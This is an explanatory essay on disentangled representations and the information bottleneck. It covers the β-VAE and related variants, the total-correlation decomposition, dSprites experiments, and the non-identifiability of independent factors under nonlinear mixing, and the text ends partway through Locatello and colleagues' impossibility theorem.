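# Disentangled representations and the information bottleneck: do learned invariances track independent factors of variation?

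## Factors of variation, invariance and information

A neural network turns an input image into a list of numbers, called the representation, and all its later computation depends on that list. Two photographs of the same cup, one taken from the left and one from the right, may give nearly the same list or two very different ones. Representation learning, a branch of machine learning, studies what these lists contain and how training shapes them. Much of this research assumes that a few underlying quantities, called factors of variation, together determine each observation. For the cup, they might be its shape, its position, its colour and the direction of the light. Roughly, a representation is disentangled if each of its numbers responds to only one factor, and it is invariant to a factor if it carries no information about that factor.

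A trained network ignores some changes in its input and separates others, but there is no obvious reason why these changes must correspond to factors a person would name. A network could just as well ignore some mixture of position and brightness that has no name. Two lines of theory nevertheless predict that limiting information will push a network towards the real factors. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, trained networks to rebuild images through a restricted channel and expected separate coordinates to represent separate factors. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, studied networks that predict a label, and derived both invariance to whatever is irrelevant to the label and independence of the representation's components. The word "disentangled" has a different meaning in each line of work.

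### dSprites

It helps to have a dataset where the factors are not in doubt. Matthey, Higgins and colleagues (2017), in *dSprites*, generated 737,280 images of 64 by 64 pixels, each showing one white shape on a black background. The shape is a square, an ellipse or a heart. It comes in 6 sizes, 40 orientations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions, and 3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 is 737,280, so every combination appears exactly once. (The dataset's description lists colour as a sixth factor, but its only value is white.)

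When a dSprites image is drawn at random, its five factors are exactly independent, and because the images contain no noise, the factors determine every pixel. Matthey and colleagues intended the dataset as a unit test, since a method that cannot find the factors here is unlikely to find them in photographs, where factors are correlated and nobody has a full list of them. Even in dSprites, the image does not always reveal the orientation, because a square looks the same after a 90-degree rotation.

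### Entropy, divergence and dependence

The entropy of a variable, H(a) = −Σ p(a) log p(a), measures how uncertain its value is. It is in bits when the logarithm is base 2. In dSprites, horizontal and vertical position each take 32 equally likely values, so each has an entropy of 5 bits. Shape has log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, size has 2.58 and orientation has 5.32. Entropies of independent variables add up, which gives about 19.5 bits for all five factors together.

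The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q), compares two distributions. It is zero when p and q are equal and positive otherwise. With base-2 logarithms, it is the average number of extra bits per message needed to encode data that follow p with a code designed for q. If the data are all hearts and the code is designed for three equally frequent shapes, each image takes 1.58 extra bits. If the two distributions are swapped, the divergence is infinite, because a code designed only for hearts has no codeword for a square. KL divergence is therefore not a distance in the ordinary sense, since it depends on the order of the distributions.

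Mutual information, I(a;b) = H(a) − H(a|b), is the reduction in uncertainty about a from learning b, where H(a|b) is the entropy that remains in a once b is known. If a latent coordinate records only whether the sprite is in the left or right half of the image, learning it cuts the uncertainty about horizontal position from 5 bits to 4, so the mutual information is 1 bit. The coordinate carries 0 bits about shape. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, point out that mutual information does not change under any invertible transformation of its variables. If a representation has one factor per coordinate, mixing the coordinates reversibly therefore leaves I(z;x) unchanged. This means that a limit on I(z;x) alone does not favor coordinates that separate the factors over coordinates that mix them.

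Total correlation does depend on the axes. It is the KL divergence between the joint distribution of the coordinates and the product of their marginal distributions. For discrete coordinates, it equals the sum of their entropies minus their joint entropy, TC(z) = Σ H(zᵢ) − H(z). If two coordinates both record whether the sprite is on the left or right, they have 1 bit each and 1 bit jointly, so TC is 1 bit. Suppose instead that three coordinates record left or right, top or bottom, and whether the sprite is in one of the two quadrants on the main diagonal. Any two of these are independent, so checking them in pairs would miss the dependence among all three. Together they hold only 2 bits, so TC is again 1 bit.

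### The variational autoencoder

The β-VAE modifies the variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling (2013) introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*. A VAE has two networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes an image x and outputs a mean μⱼ and a standard deviation σⱼ for each coordinate of a latent vector z. Each coordinate is then sampled as zⱼ = μⱼ + σⱼεⱼ, where ε is standard Gaussian noise. The decoder takes z and outputs a probability distribution over images. Because the randomness comes from ε, which is generated outside both networks, gradients can pass through the sampling step, and gradient descent can train the encoder and decoder together.

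Ideally training would maximise log p(x), the log-probability of the data under a model that first draws z from a fixed prior p(z), a standard Gaussian with independent coordinates, and then draws x from the decoder. For a neural decoder nobody can compute this directly, since it requires an integral over all z. Kingma and Welling use an identity instead. Write q(z|x) for the encoder's distribution and p(z|x) for the true distribution of latent vectors given the image. Then

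log p(x) = KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x)) + L(x).

The divergence is never negative, so L(x) is a lower bound on log p(x), and it works out to

L(x) = E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)),

with the expectation over draws from the encoder. This is the objective that training maximises. The first term rewards good reconstruction. The second is a charge for departing from the prior, and in the Gaussian case each coordinate costs ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) nats. A coordinate with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image costs nothing and is pure noise. One with μ = 1 and σ = 0.1 costs about 2.3 nats, or 3.3 bits. So the model pays for every coordinate it uses, and pays more for precision.

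Kim and Mnih (2018) show in *Disentangling by Factorising* that the VAE's KL term, averaged over the dataset, equals I(z;x) plus the divergence between the overall distribution of z and the prior. The average is therefore never less than I(z;x), so the VAE already limits the information z carries about x. The β-VAE tightens this limit by multiplying the KL term by β.

### The information bottleneck

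A VAE has to reconstruct the whole image, even though most of it doesn't matter for many purposes. *The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) gives a formal definition of what is relevant in a signal. Take speech as an example. A transcript has far lower entropy than the sound wave, so one can compress a recording enormously without losing any of the words. But a different part of the signal is relevant to identifying the speaker. The method therefore uses a second variable y (the words, or the speaker) to define relevance, and chooses a representation z of x that minimises I(z;x) − βI(z;y).

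Achille and Soatto write the same trade-off as

H(y|z) + βI(z;x).

Since H(y|z) = H(y) − I(z;y), and H(y) is constant for given data, the two expressions differ only in which term β multiplies, and one β is the reciprocal of the other. The two are easy to confuse because a large β means more detail in the 1999 paper but more compression in Achille and Soatto.

The representation z is a function of x, possibly with added noise, so it cannot carry more information about y than x does (the data processing inequality). It is sufficient if it carries just as much, I(z;y) = I(x;y), and minimal if it also has the smallest I(z;x) of any sufficient representation. Classical statistics has a stricter notion, the minimal sufficient statistic, which is a function of every other sufficient statistic. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy describe the information bottleneck as a relaxation of this notion that allows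 noise and approximation.

Let the label y be the shape of the sprite, and compare three representations, with β = 0.1 and all quantities in bits:

| Representation | H(y\|z) | I(z;x) | H(y\|z) + 0.1 · I(z;x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole image | 0 | 19.49 | 1.95 |
| Shape only | 0 | 1.58 | 0.16 |
| A constant | 1.58 | 0 | 1.58 |

The first two are sufficient, and only the second is minimal. The second is better than the other two for any β between 0 and 1, while the constant is best above 1. At β = 0 the first two tie. The label term alone does not favor discarding information, so if a network trained only to predict labels does discard some, the cause must be something else, such as noise or the training procedure.

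### Four senses of "disentangled"

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) note in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no formal definition of disentanglement is widely accepted. At least four definitions are in use, and a representation can satisfy one while failing another.

In the β-VAE paper, Higgins and colleagues call a representation disentangled when single latent units are sensitive to single factors and relatively invariant to the others. Kim and Mnih use nearly the same wording, and both papers credit the review *Representation Learning* by Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012; journal version 2013). The review's description is looser, because Bengio, Courville and Vincent expect some factors, such as an object's position in space, to need a group of numbers. In *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013), Bengio requires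 only that a simple transformation can recover each factor, ideally from a few elements of the representation.

Later work split disentanglement into modularity (each coordinate carries at most one factor), compactness (each factor sits in one coordinate) and explicitness (the code determines the factors). Zhang and Sugiyama (2023), in *A Category-theoretical Meta-analysis of Definitions of Disentanglement*, show that modularity is not enough, because an encoder that maps every image to the same point is perfectly modular but useless. Explicitness is not enough either, because a rotation of the factor space preserves all the information but mixes the factors. They take the two together as the defining properties. Compactness is more doubtful. *Measuring Disentanglement* (2020), a review of metrics, gives the example of an angle stored as one number between 0 and 2π. The number jumps at the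 end of each full turn, so two neighbouring orientations get codes at opposite ends of the range, a problem that using two coordinates avoids.

**Zero total correlation.** Achille and Soatto call z disentangled when its components are independent, TC(z) = 0. This definition doesn't mention factors of variation, so a code can satisfy it without capturing anything a person would recognise. Kim and Mnih observe that a code of pure noise has zero total correlation and carries no information about the data. A code can also have zero total correlation and keep all the information about the factors, but still mix them. In dSprites, with the x and y positions numbered from 0 to 31, two coordinates could be x + y and x + 2y, both modulo 32. The pair determines x and y exactly, and the two coordinates are exactly independent, but moving the sprite one step sideways or one step up changes both. Locatello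 and colleagues prove that such mixed counterparts exist very generally.

Conversely, a code can separate the factors correctly and still have dependent coordinates. If we remove from dSprites every image with a large sprite in the left half or a small one in the right half, size and horizontal position share 1 bit of information. A code that gives each factor its own coordinate is as good as before in the first sense, but its total correlation is now 1 bit. Training that drives this to zero would damage a correct representation. Kim and Mnih concede that a definition that doesn't allow correlated factors suits synthetic data better than most realistic data.

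Disentanglement can mean **recovery of the true factors**. This sense comes from independent component analysis, the problem of separating a mixed signal into its sources. A method succeeds if its coordinates are the true factors up to reordering and rescaling, which is stricter than requiring one coordinate per factor. For example, a coordinate that lists a sprite's 32 horizontal positions in shuffled order responds to one factor and loses no information. But its value would jump around as the sprite moved smoothly across the image, and no rescaling would turn it back into position. Recovery depends on the data as well as the network, because the observations and stated assumptions must be enough to determine the factors (identifiability). The factors are identifiable in linear mixtures of independent non-Gaussian sources but, as Locatello and colleagues recount, generally not in nonlinear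 mixtures.

**Symmetry.** Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, start from transformations of the world instead of factors. Their example is a small grid on which one object can step sideways, step vertically, or change colour around a circle of hues, and an object that leaves one edge reappears at the opposite one. One can combine and undo these changes, so they form a group G, and it splits into a product of three subgroups, G = Gₓ × G_y × G_c. Let f be the map from states of the world to representations. The representation is disentangled with respect to this split if three conditions hold:

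1. The group also acts on the space of representations Z.
2. The map f is equivariant, f(g·w) = g·f(w): changing the world and then encoding it gives the same result as encoding it and then making the matching change in Z.
3. Z splits into subspaces, one per subgroup, and each subgroup affects only its own.

A neat solution represents each of the three quantities as a position on its own circle, using two real numbers per circle and six in all. A step to the right moves the position on the first circle by one increment and leaves the other two unchanged. The VAE variant that Higgins and colleagues trained on the grid learned a similar representation, with a separate axis for each of the three changes, but the axes were straight lines, so the wrap-around was lost.

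The symmetry-based definition allows subspaces with any number of dimensions and any basis, so some codes satisfy it but fail the other definitions. For example, encoding orientation in dSprites as the pair (cos θ, sin θ) is ideal under the symmetry-based definition. But this code uses two coordinates for one factor, which violates the strict requirement of one coordinate per factor. Its total correlation is also about 3.4 bits for forty evenly spaced angles, because each coordinate nearly determines the other. Another example is encoding position as x + y and x − y. Each coordinate responds to both factors, but horizontal changes move the code along one diagonal and vertical changes move it along the other, so the code still satisfies the symmetry-based definition.

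Rotation in three dimensions is the reverse case. Suppose a dataset's maker rotates an object by three angles, one about each axis, and a code lists those angles. Each coordinate then recovers one factor perfectly. But the result of two quarter turns about different axes depends on their order, so the group of rotations does not split into three independent parts, and Higgins and colleagues conclude that all of orientation belongs in one subspace.

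Symmetry alone does not explain why we name some factors and not others, because a symmetry group may split in several ways, including ways that mix colour with position. Higgins and colleagues assume that a "natural" split exists and that someone supplies it, though they suggest that an agent could discover it by acting on the world. Their definition specifies what it means for a representation to respect a given set of factors, but not how to choose that set.

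### Discarding a factor and keeping it apart

Invariance and disentanglement are easy to confuse because each coordinate of a disentangled representation is invariant to the other factors. The coordinate for size, for example, doesn't respond to position. The representation as a whole still responds to both. Bengio and colleagues describe the central difference as "the preservation of information". Formally, a nuisance n is a variable that affects the input but is independent of the label, I(y;n) = 0, and a representation z is invariant to it when I(z;n) = 0. If the label is shape, then size, orientation and position in dSprites are all nuisances, and the minimal sufficient representation discards them, which removes 17.9 of the 19.5 bits of information in the factors. If the label is horizontal position instead, shape is a nuisance.

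Bengio and colleagues preferred disentangling because one seldom knows in advance which factors will matter, and a representation may have to serve several tasks. It is therefore safer to separate as many factors as possible and discard as little as possible. Given a video of people, for example, someone may later want to know who they are, what they are doing or their pose relative to the camera. Higgins and colleagues made the same distinction in their 2018 paper. They cited Achille and Soatto's work as part of a tradition in which disentangling means separating nuisances to discard them, and said they used the word differently.

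Disentanglement and the information bottleneck therefore need different evidence. A β-VAE is trained to reconstruct the whole image, so the natural test is whether its coordinates correspond to factors such as shape and size. A classifier may discard whatever its label does not require, so the test is whether the discarded information matches a nuisance factor that a person would name. A shape classifier that reduced every image to one of three values would succeed completely at invariance but would not show how to represent position.

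The contrast is less sharp in practice. A classifier may discard nuisances, but it can keep them without penalty unless something in its training penalizes information. A VAE's loss does penalize information, so the model may drop a factor if encoding it improves the reconstruction by less than it adds to the penalty. One β-VAE that Kim and Mnih trained on dSprites had coordinates for horizontal position, vertical position and size, but none for orientation.

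## How the β-VAE and its variants separate factors

A VAE's objective charges for every coordinate that departs from the prior, so a simple way to get a more economical code is to raise the price. Higgins and colleagues arrived at the β-VAE from a constrained problem: get the best possible reconstruction while keeping KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) below some limit ε. The usual method for such problems moves the limit into the objective with a multiplier, here β, which gives

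L(x) = E[log p(x|z)] − β KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

At β = 1 this is the ordinary VAE, and a larger β corresponds to a smaller ε. Higgins and colleagues reasoned that limited capacity would push the network to learn the most efficient code possible. They expected that code to keep the factors separate if independent factors generated the images.

### One image through the network

A dSprites image of a heart near the left edge has 4,096 pixels, each black or white. The encoder that Higgins and colleagues used for this dataset passes the pixels through two layers of 1,200 units and outputs ten means and ten standard deviations. Suppose the third coordinate tracks horizontal position, and the encoder outputs μ = −1.5 and σ = 0.1 for it. The noise step draws a random number, say 0.4, and sets z₃ = −1.5 + 0.1 × 0.4 = −1.46.

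The decoder uses the ten sampled numbers to compute the probability that each of the 4,096 pixels is white. The reconstruction term is the sum of the log-probabilities of the actual pixel values. A white pixel lowers this sum by 0.11 nats if its predicted probability of being white is 0.9, and by 4.6 nats if it is 0.01. Drawing a heart a few pixels from its true place therefore lowers the sum a great deal, because many pixels are wrong.

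The KL term for z₃ is ½(1.5² + 0.01 − 1 − ln 0.01), or about 2.9 nats, and multiplying it by β = 4 gives 11.7. Gradient descent then adjusts both networks to improve the total.

### What a coordinate must earn

The cost of 2.9 nats is for one image, and what matters for training is the average. Suppose a coordinate has noise variance 0.01 for every image, and its mean varies across the dataset around zero with variance 0.99, so that its total variance is 1. Its average cost is

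½(0.99 + 0.01 − 1 − ln 0.01) = 2.30 nats.

The coordinate is worth keeping only if it improves the reconstruction by more than its KL penalty, which is 9.2 nats per image at β = 4 and 2.3 at β = 1.

The network can also keep a coordinate but make it less precise. Suppose noise of variance σ² adds aσ² nats of reconstruction error, where a is large if the image depends heavily on this coordinate. With total variance 1, the average KL cost is −½ ln σ², so the quantity to minimise is

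aσ² − (β/2) ln σ².

The minimum is at σ² = β/(2a). Raising β from 1 to 4 quadruples the best noise variance and blurs the reconstruction. If a is below β/2, the best choice is σ² = 1, which makes the coordinate pure noise, so the code loses whatever that coordinate encoded. This is a simplified model (real reconstruction error isn't linear in the noise variance), but it shows that blurring and dropped factors have the same cause.

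A coordinate carrying 2.3 nats of information can improve the reconstruction by 9.2 nats because the decoder treats the pixels as independent once z is known. Moving the sprite changes many pixels together, and the loss counts each pixel's error separately, so a little information about position greatly reduces the total error.

If the decoder were flexible enough to model the dependence between pixels by itself, the β-VAE would do best by ignoring z. *Learning Discrete and Continuous Factors of Data via Alternating Disentanglement* (2019) shows that, apart from a constant, the β-VAE objective is a lower bound on I(x;z) minus β times the average KL term. The average KL term is at least I(x;z), so for β > 1 this difference cannot exceed zero, and a code of pure noise already reaches zero. The β-VAE therefore learns to encode information about x in z only because its decoder is limited.

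### The first results

On dSprites, Higgins and colleagues compared a β-VAE at β = 4 with several alternatives. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in pixel space along which the images vary most, and independent component analysis (ICA) treats the pixels as linear mixtures of independent sources. InfoGAN trains a generator to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones and from which some of the generator's random inputs can be recovered. DC-IGN is a partly supervised model. The score is the accuracy of a linear classifier that predicts, from differences between the codes of paired images, which of four factors the images in each pair share. Random guessing would give 25%.

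| Representation | Score |
|---|---|
| DC-IGN | 99.3% |
| β-VAE, β = 4 | 99.2% |
| PCA | 84.9% |
| InfoGAN | 73.5% |
| VAE, β = 1 | 61.6% |
| Raw pixels | 45.8% |
| Untrained VAE | 44.1% |
| ICA | 42.0% |

The networks with β = 4 and β = 1 score very differently, although they have the same architecture. ICA's low score also fits the paper's warning that independent coordinates need not correspond to the factors, though Higgins and colleagues had to run ICA on two shapes at a time because of memory limits.

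The 99.2% score ignores shape, since the four factors it covers are the two positions, size and rotation. Higgins and colleagues also trained ten copies of each model, scored each copy three times, and discarded the lower half of the thirty scores to remove runs that had diverged. The table therefore reflects the better runs and gives little indication of how often training fails.

A second test measured how accurately a linear classifier could predict the value of each factor from the code. The β-VAE had the highest average accuracy, 43%, but it reached only 50% on shape, where guessing gives 33%. PCA did better on position (about 60% against 51%), and ICA did better on shape (60%). The β-VAE had separated the factors well, but a linear classifier could not easily predict all of them from its code.

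Higgins and colleagues found one coordinate each for horizontal position, vertical position and size. Two more encoded rotation, roughly as a sine and a cosine. These went through one cycle per full turn for the heart, two for the ellipse and four for the square, matching each shape's symmetry. At β = 1, nearly every coordinate mixed at least two factors. Higgins and colleagues write that alignment with factors a person would pick is "not guaranteed" but was very common in practice.

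For photographs and 3D models, researchers had no score and relied on *latent traversals*, varying a single coordinate and looking at the decoded images. On the CelebA dataset of celebrity faces, the β-VAE had separate coordinates for head direction, emotion and hair style, while the VAE mixed head direction with emotion and gender. InfoGAN sometimes captured the presence of sunglasses, which the β-VAE did not cleanly separate. On images of chairs, the β-VAE separated viewing angle, width and leg style, and it could generate an armchair on a round office-chair base, a combination absent from the data. These examples suggest that the β-VAE separates factors, but a person chose them and named the changes.

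The values of β in these experiments range from 4 on dSprites to 250 on CelebA. They are hard to compare directly because the reconstruction error is summed over N pixel values and the KL term over M latent coordinates. Higgins and colleagues therefore suggest the normalised value βM/N, which is about 0.01 for dSprites and 0.65 for CelebA. On dSprites, the disentanglement score followed an inverted U as β rose, because a low β left the factors mixed and a very high one forced the code to combine several of them. Models with more latent coordinates needed a larger β.

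When Higgins and colleagues thinned out the factor values, so that neighbouring images differed by more pixels, the disentanglement score fell. A subset with about 55% of the images but the original fine spacing still gave a disentangled code. So the β-VAE seems to need small, smooth changes between images, not just enough images.

### What the penalty contains

None of this explains why a heavier KL term should separate anything. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, looked for the answer by splitting the term into three parts. Let q(z) be the distribution of codes over the whole dataset, that is, the average of q(z|x) over all images, and let q(zⱼ) be its marginal for coordinate j. The prior has independent coordinates, p(z) = ∏ p(zⱼ), so one can multiply and divide by q(z) and by ∏ q(zⱼ) to get

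log [q(z|x)/p(z)] = log [q(z|x)/q(z)] + log [q(z)/∏ q(zⱼ)] + Σ log [q(zⱼ)/p(zⱼ)].

Averaging over images and over the noise turns the left side into the average KL term. On the right, each average is a quantity with a name:

average KL = I(x;z) + TC(z) + Σ KL(q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ)).

Averaged over the data, the β-VAE's KL penalty is the sum of the information that the code carries about the input, the total correlation of the code's coordinates, and the mismatch between each coordinate's overall distribution and the prior.

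A redundant coordinate shows what the second part does. Suppose the earlier coordinate, with noise variance 0.01 and total variance 1, has a Gaussian overall distribution, and we add a second coordinate with the same mean and independent noise of the same variance. The KL penalty for the pair is 4.61 nats. Together they carry 2.65 nats of information, only 0.35 more than one coordinate alone, because the copy only helps average out noise. The remaining 1.96 nats are total correlation. So even a plain VAE penalises encoding the same information twice, and β multiplies that penalty.

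But β also multiplies the penalty on the information the latents carry about the input, which makes the reconstructions worse. Chen and colleagues, and independently Kim and Mnih, concluded that one should increase only the weight on total correlation.

| Method | Weight on information | Weight on total correlation | Weight on mismatch with prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| β-VAE | β | β | β |
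| FactorVAE | 1 | 1 + γ | 1 |
| β-TCVAE | 1 | β | 1 |

FactorVAE (Kim and Mnih) and β-TCVAE (Chen and colleagues) have the same objective when β = 1 + γ. They differ in how they estimate total correlation, which is hard to compute because it depends on q(z). For dSprites, q(z) is a mixture of 737,280 Gaussians, and evaluating it exactly at every training step would require a pass through the whole dataset.

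**FactorVAE** estimates the total correlation adversarially. It shuffles each coordinate separately across a batch of codes, so a shuffled code may have its first coordinate from one image and its second from another. Shuffling keeps each coordinate's distribution but destroys the dependence between coordinates. A second network, the discriminator, learns to output the probability D(z) that a code is unshuffled, and the average of log [D(z)/(1 − D(z))] over unshuffled codes estimates the total correlation. The VAE trains to reduce this estimate while the discriminator keeps learning. Kim and Mnih found that the estimate was consistently too low. The true value still fell during training, and fell further with larger γ, so the gradients were good enough to reduce it.

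**β-TCVAE** needs no second network. For a code zᵢ sampled from one image in a batch of M, out of N images in the dataset, it approximates q(zᵢ) by

(1/NM) Σⱼ q(zᵢ|xⱼ),

where the sum runs over the batch. A code has almost no probability under most images other than its own, so a random batch that happened to exclude its own image would give an estimate near zero. Here the batch always includes that image, and the extra factor of 1/N corrects for its being there every time. The resulting estimate of the average log q(z) is biased downwards, but it adds no training loop and no further settings to tune.

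**DIP-VAE**, by Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan, penalises covariance, which is easier to compute. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (Lang, Rahman and Liu, 2026) describes its two versions. DIP-VAE-I computes the covariance matrix of the encoder's means over the dataset, and adds penalties that push the off-diagonal entries towards 0 and the diagonal entries towards 1. DIP-VAE-II does the same with the covariance of the sampled codes, which differs only on the diagonal because the encoder's noise is independent across coordinates. A coordinate of pure noise has variance 1, so it satisfies DIP-VAE-II, but DIP-VAE-I penalises it because its mean never varies.

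Zero covariance is a weaker condition than independence. The code (cos θ, sin θ) for rotation has zero covariance over a full turn despite its high total correlation, so DIP-VAE would allow it.

### Which factors come first

Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, explain the β-VAE by the limited capacity of its latent code. They treat each coordinate as a noisy channel. When the code carries little information, the distributions for different images are wide and overlap, so the decoder often receives a point that could have come from another image. This confusion increases reconstruction error least when the two images look similar. A tight limit on capacity therefore favours codes in which neighbouring points decode to similar images.

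"Understanding disentangling in β-VAE" compares two models trained on images of a single blurred dot that varied only in position. The VAE with β = 1 spread the dot's horizontal and vertical position over four latent coordinates, and at some points a small change in the code made the dot jump or appear twice. With β = 150, the model used two coordinates and the dot moved smoothly.

The second part of the account explains the order in which the model encodes factors. When capacity is very small, the model does best to encode the factor that reduces reconstruction error most per nat. In dSprites that factor is position, since a sprite drawn in the wrong place gets most of its pixels wrong. As capacity grows, the model encodes position more precisely, until using the next nat to encode size would reduce the error more.

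To test this, Burgess and colleagues trained a decoder to draw dSprites images directly from the true factors. They passed each factor through its own channel with learned scaling and noise, and raised the total KL budget from 0.5 to 25 nats during training. Below 5 nats, the model used only horizontal and vertical position, with capacity split equally between them. It began to allocate capacity to size at around 6 nats, and the drawings varied in size once the budget reached 7.3 nats. The drawings had the right shapes at 15.4 nats and the right rotations at 23.8.

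This is good evidence about the order in which factors become worth encoding. It can't show that a β-VAE would discover those factors, because Burgess and colleagues supplied them. The budget is also larger than the amount of information used. All the factors in dSprites amount to 19.5 bits, or 13.5 nats, so when the budget was 23.8 nats, at least 10 of them were not information about the factors. The channels were independent, so the excess can't be total correlation, which leaves mismatch with the Gaussian prior.

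Burgess and colleagues suggest that a new factor gets its own coordinate because different factors need different precision, and the encoder can set the noise only coordinate by coordinate. But if horizontal and vertical position need the same precision, as their equal shares suggest, this argument doesn't explain why the coordinates follow those axes rather than the two diagonals. A fuller explanation has to consider the decoder's geometry.

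The capacity account did lead to a new training method, which later work calls **AnnealedVAE**. Its objective is

E[log p(x|z)] − γ |KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) − C|,

where C is a target that rises during training. Burgess and colleagues set γ to 1,000, which holds the KL term close to C, and raised C from 0 to 25 nats over 100,000 steps on dSprites. The idea is for the model to settle on coordinates for the most valuable factors while capacity is scarce, and to add the others later without disturbing them. On a coloured version of dSprites, the traversals showed separate coordinates for both positions, size, shape and rotation, plus three for colour, and the reconstructions were hard to tell from the originals by eye. The paper gives no disentanglement scores for this model.

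### Reconstruction against separation

Some methods sacrifice less reconstruction quality than others. Kim and Mnih compared the β-VAE and FactorVAE on dSprites at their best settings, with ten random seeds for each. Both had a reconstruction error of about 45, but on the disentanglement metric Kim and Mnih proposed, FactorVAE had a mean score of about 0.82 and the β-VAE about 0.73. On 3D Shapes, a dataset of simple coloured scenes, their best mean scores were similar, but FactorVAE had a lower reconstruction error (3,515, compared with 3,570 for the β-VAE). Both methods had trouble with shape and rotation on dSprites. On 3D Shapes, the best runs scored a perfect 1.00, but many seeds failed to separate shape from size.

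Chen and colleagues found a similar advantage for β-TCVAE. As β rose, it modeled the data and separated the factors better than the β-VAE did. On images of chairs, it also found coordinates for the material and for the rotation of a swivel chair's legs, subtle properties that a heavy penalty on information might well remove. But about half of its runs could still do poorly, even when only the random starting point differed.

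In one of their experiments, they removed the penalty on information but kept the one on total correlation, and saw no significant difference in performance. If limiting information were what separates the factors, performance should have dropped. AnnealedVAE is also evidence against that explanation, since it allows a lot of information by the end of training. It may be that the limit matters early in training, as Burgess and colleagues propose, and that the final amount of information hardly matters. Total correlation does not fully explain separation either, since it tracked separation less closely across β-VAE models than across β-TCVAE models.

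A fixed β can suit a dataset badly. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders*, trained several kinds of VAE with ten coordinates each on five datasets, using β = 4 for every β-VAE. They counted a coordinate as active if changing it altered the reconstruction by more than a set amount. On MPI3D, which shows objects on a robot arm and has seven factors, the plain VAE had ten active coordinates and the β-VAE had eight. The β-VAE also separated the factors less well, with a mutual information gap of 0.049 compared with 0.085 for the plain VAE. This score ranges from 0 to 1 and is high when most of the information about each factor is in a single coordinate.

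Roy and colleagues conclude that β = 4 left too few coordinates for the factors on MPI3D, but eight coordinates were still active for seven factors. The number of active coordinates is also a poor guide to separation, because on dSprites β = 4 raised the gap from 0.005 to 0.118 with all ten still active. A more likely problem on MPI3D is that the remaining coordinates carried too little information, since the average effect of changing one fell from 4.7 to 2.6 on Roy and colleagues' measure.

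Lang and colleagues report a more extreme case on CelebA, where their β-VAE at β = 150 kept one informative coordinate, against ten for a plain VAE, and had nearly twice the reconstruction error (19.6 against 10.2). Their own model, which combines a capacity target with a FactorVAE penalty, kept 14 informative coordinates with an error of 11.1. Higgins and colleagues, however, had separated several facial attributes on the same dataset with a β-VAE at β = 250. Differences in the loss could explain the contrast, because the effect of β depends on the scale of the reconstruction error. With a Gaussian decoder, for instance, doubling the assumed pixel variance has the same effect on the trade-off as doubling β.

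In their results on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the β-VAE had more informative coordinates than the plain VAE (14 against ten) but again reconstructed worse (5.1 against 3.3). This apparent contradiction may come from the counting rule, which sorts each run's coordinates into two groups by KL divergence and counts the higher group as informative. Coordinates can therefore count as informative even when they all carry very little information.

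Lang and colleagues mostly had to set β below 1 for tables of numbers, for example 0.3 for a 12-column dataset of white wines. The exception was a gene-expression dataset with 20,264 columns, for which they used 3. They suggest that small tables have little redundancy to compress. Encoding a factor that shifts thousands of values can reduce reconstruction error enough to outweigh a large penalty per nat, but encoding one that shifts only three or four usually can't.

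## Why independence alone cannot identify the true factors

FactorVAE and β-TCVAE push the coordinates of a code towards independence because the factors behind a dataset such as dSprites are independent. But independence is not enough to identify the true factors when they combine nonlinearly, as they do in images. Infinitely many other codes for the same data also have independent coordinates, and these can mix the factors completely.

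### Nonlinear mixtures

Independent component analysis can recover independent sources s from observations x = f(s) if the unknown mixing function f is linear and the sources are not Gaussian. For example, two independent sources that are each uniform between 0 and 1 fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond, whose two coordinates are dependent because the vertical coordinate can barely vary near the left or right corner. Only the original axes give independent coordinates, so searching for independent coordinates recovers them.

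The search fails if f can be nonlinear, as Hyvärinen and Pajunen established in *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (1999). For example, two observed numbers x₁ and x₂ can be turned into two independent coordinates. The first is the percentile of x₁ in the dataset, and the second is the percentile of x₂ among the data points with the same x₁. The second coordinate is uniform whatever the value of the first, so the two are independent. This works for any continuous data, but the first coordinate is only a relabelled x₁, which might be the reading of one sensor that several sources affect. In *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA* (2016), Hyvärinen and Morioka call the nonlinear problem "seriously unidentifiable", at least for data without temporal structure.

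### The impossibility theorem

Locatello and colleagues brought this result to disentanglement in 2019. Their Theorem 1 concerns any random vector z with d > 1 independent coordinates and a density p(z) = ∏ p(zᵢ). It states that there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f, from the set of possible values of z onto itself, with two properties:

1. ∂fᵢ(u)/∂uⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j and almost every u, so every coordinate of f(z) responds to every coordinate of z.
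2. P(f(z) ≤ u) = P(z ≤ u) for all u, so f(z) has the same joint distribution as z.

The simplest case has two independent standard normal variables, z₁ and z₂. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives

w₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and w₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2.

The joint density of z₁ and z₂ is proportional to exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin. Rotation doesn't change that distance, so w₁ and w₂ are again independent standard normal variables, even though each depends equally on z₁ and z₂.

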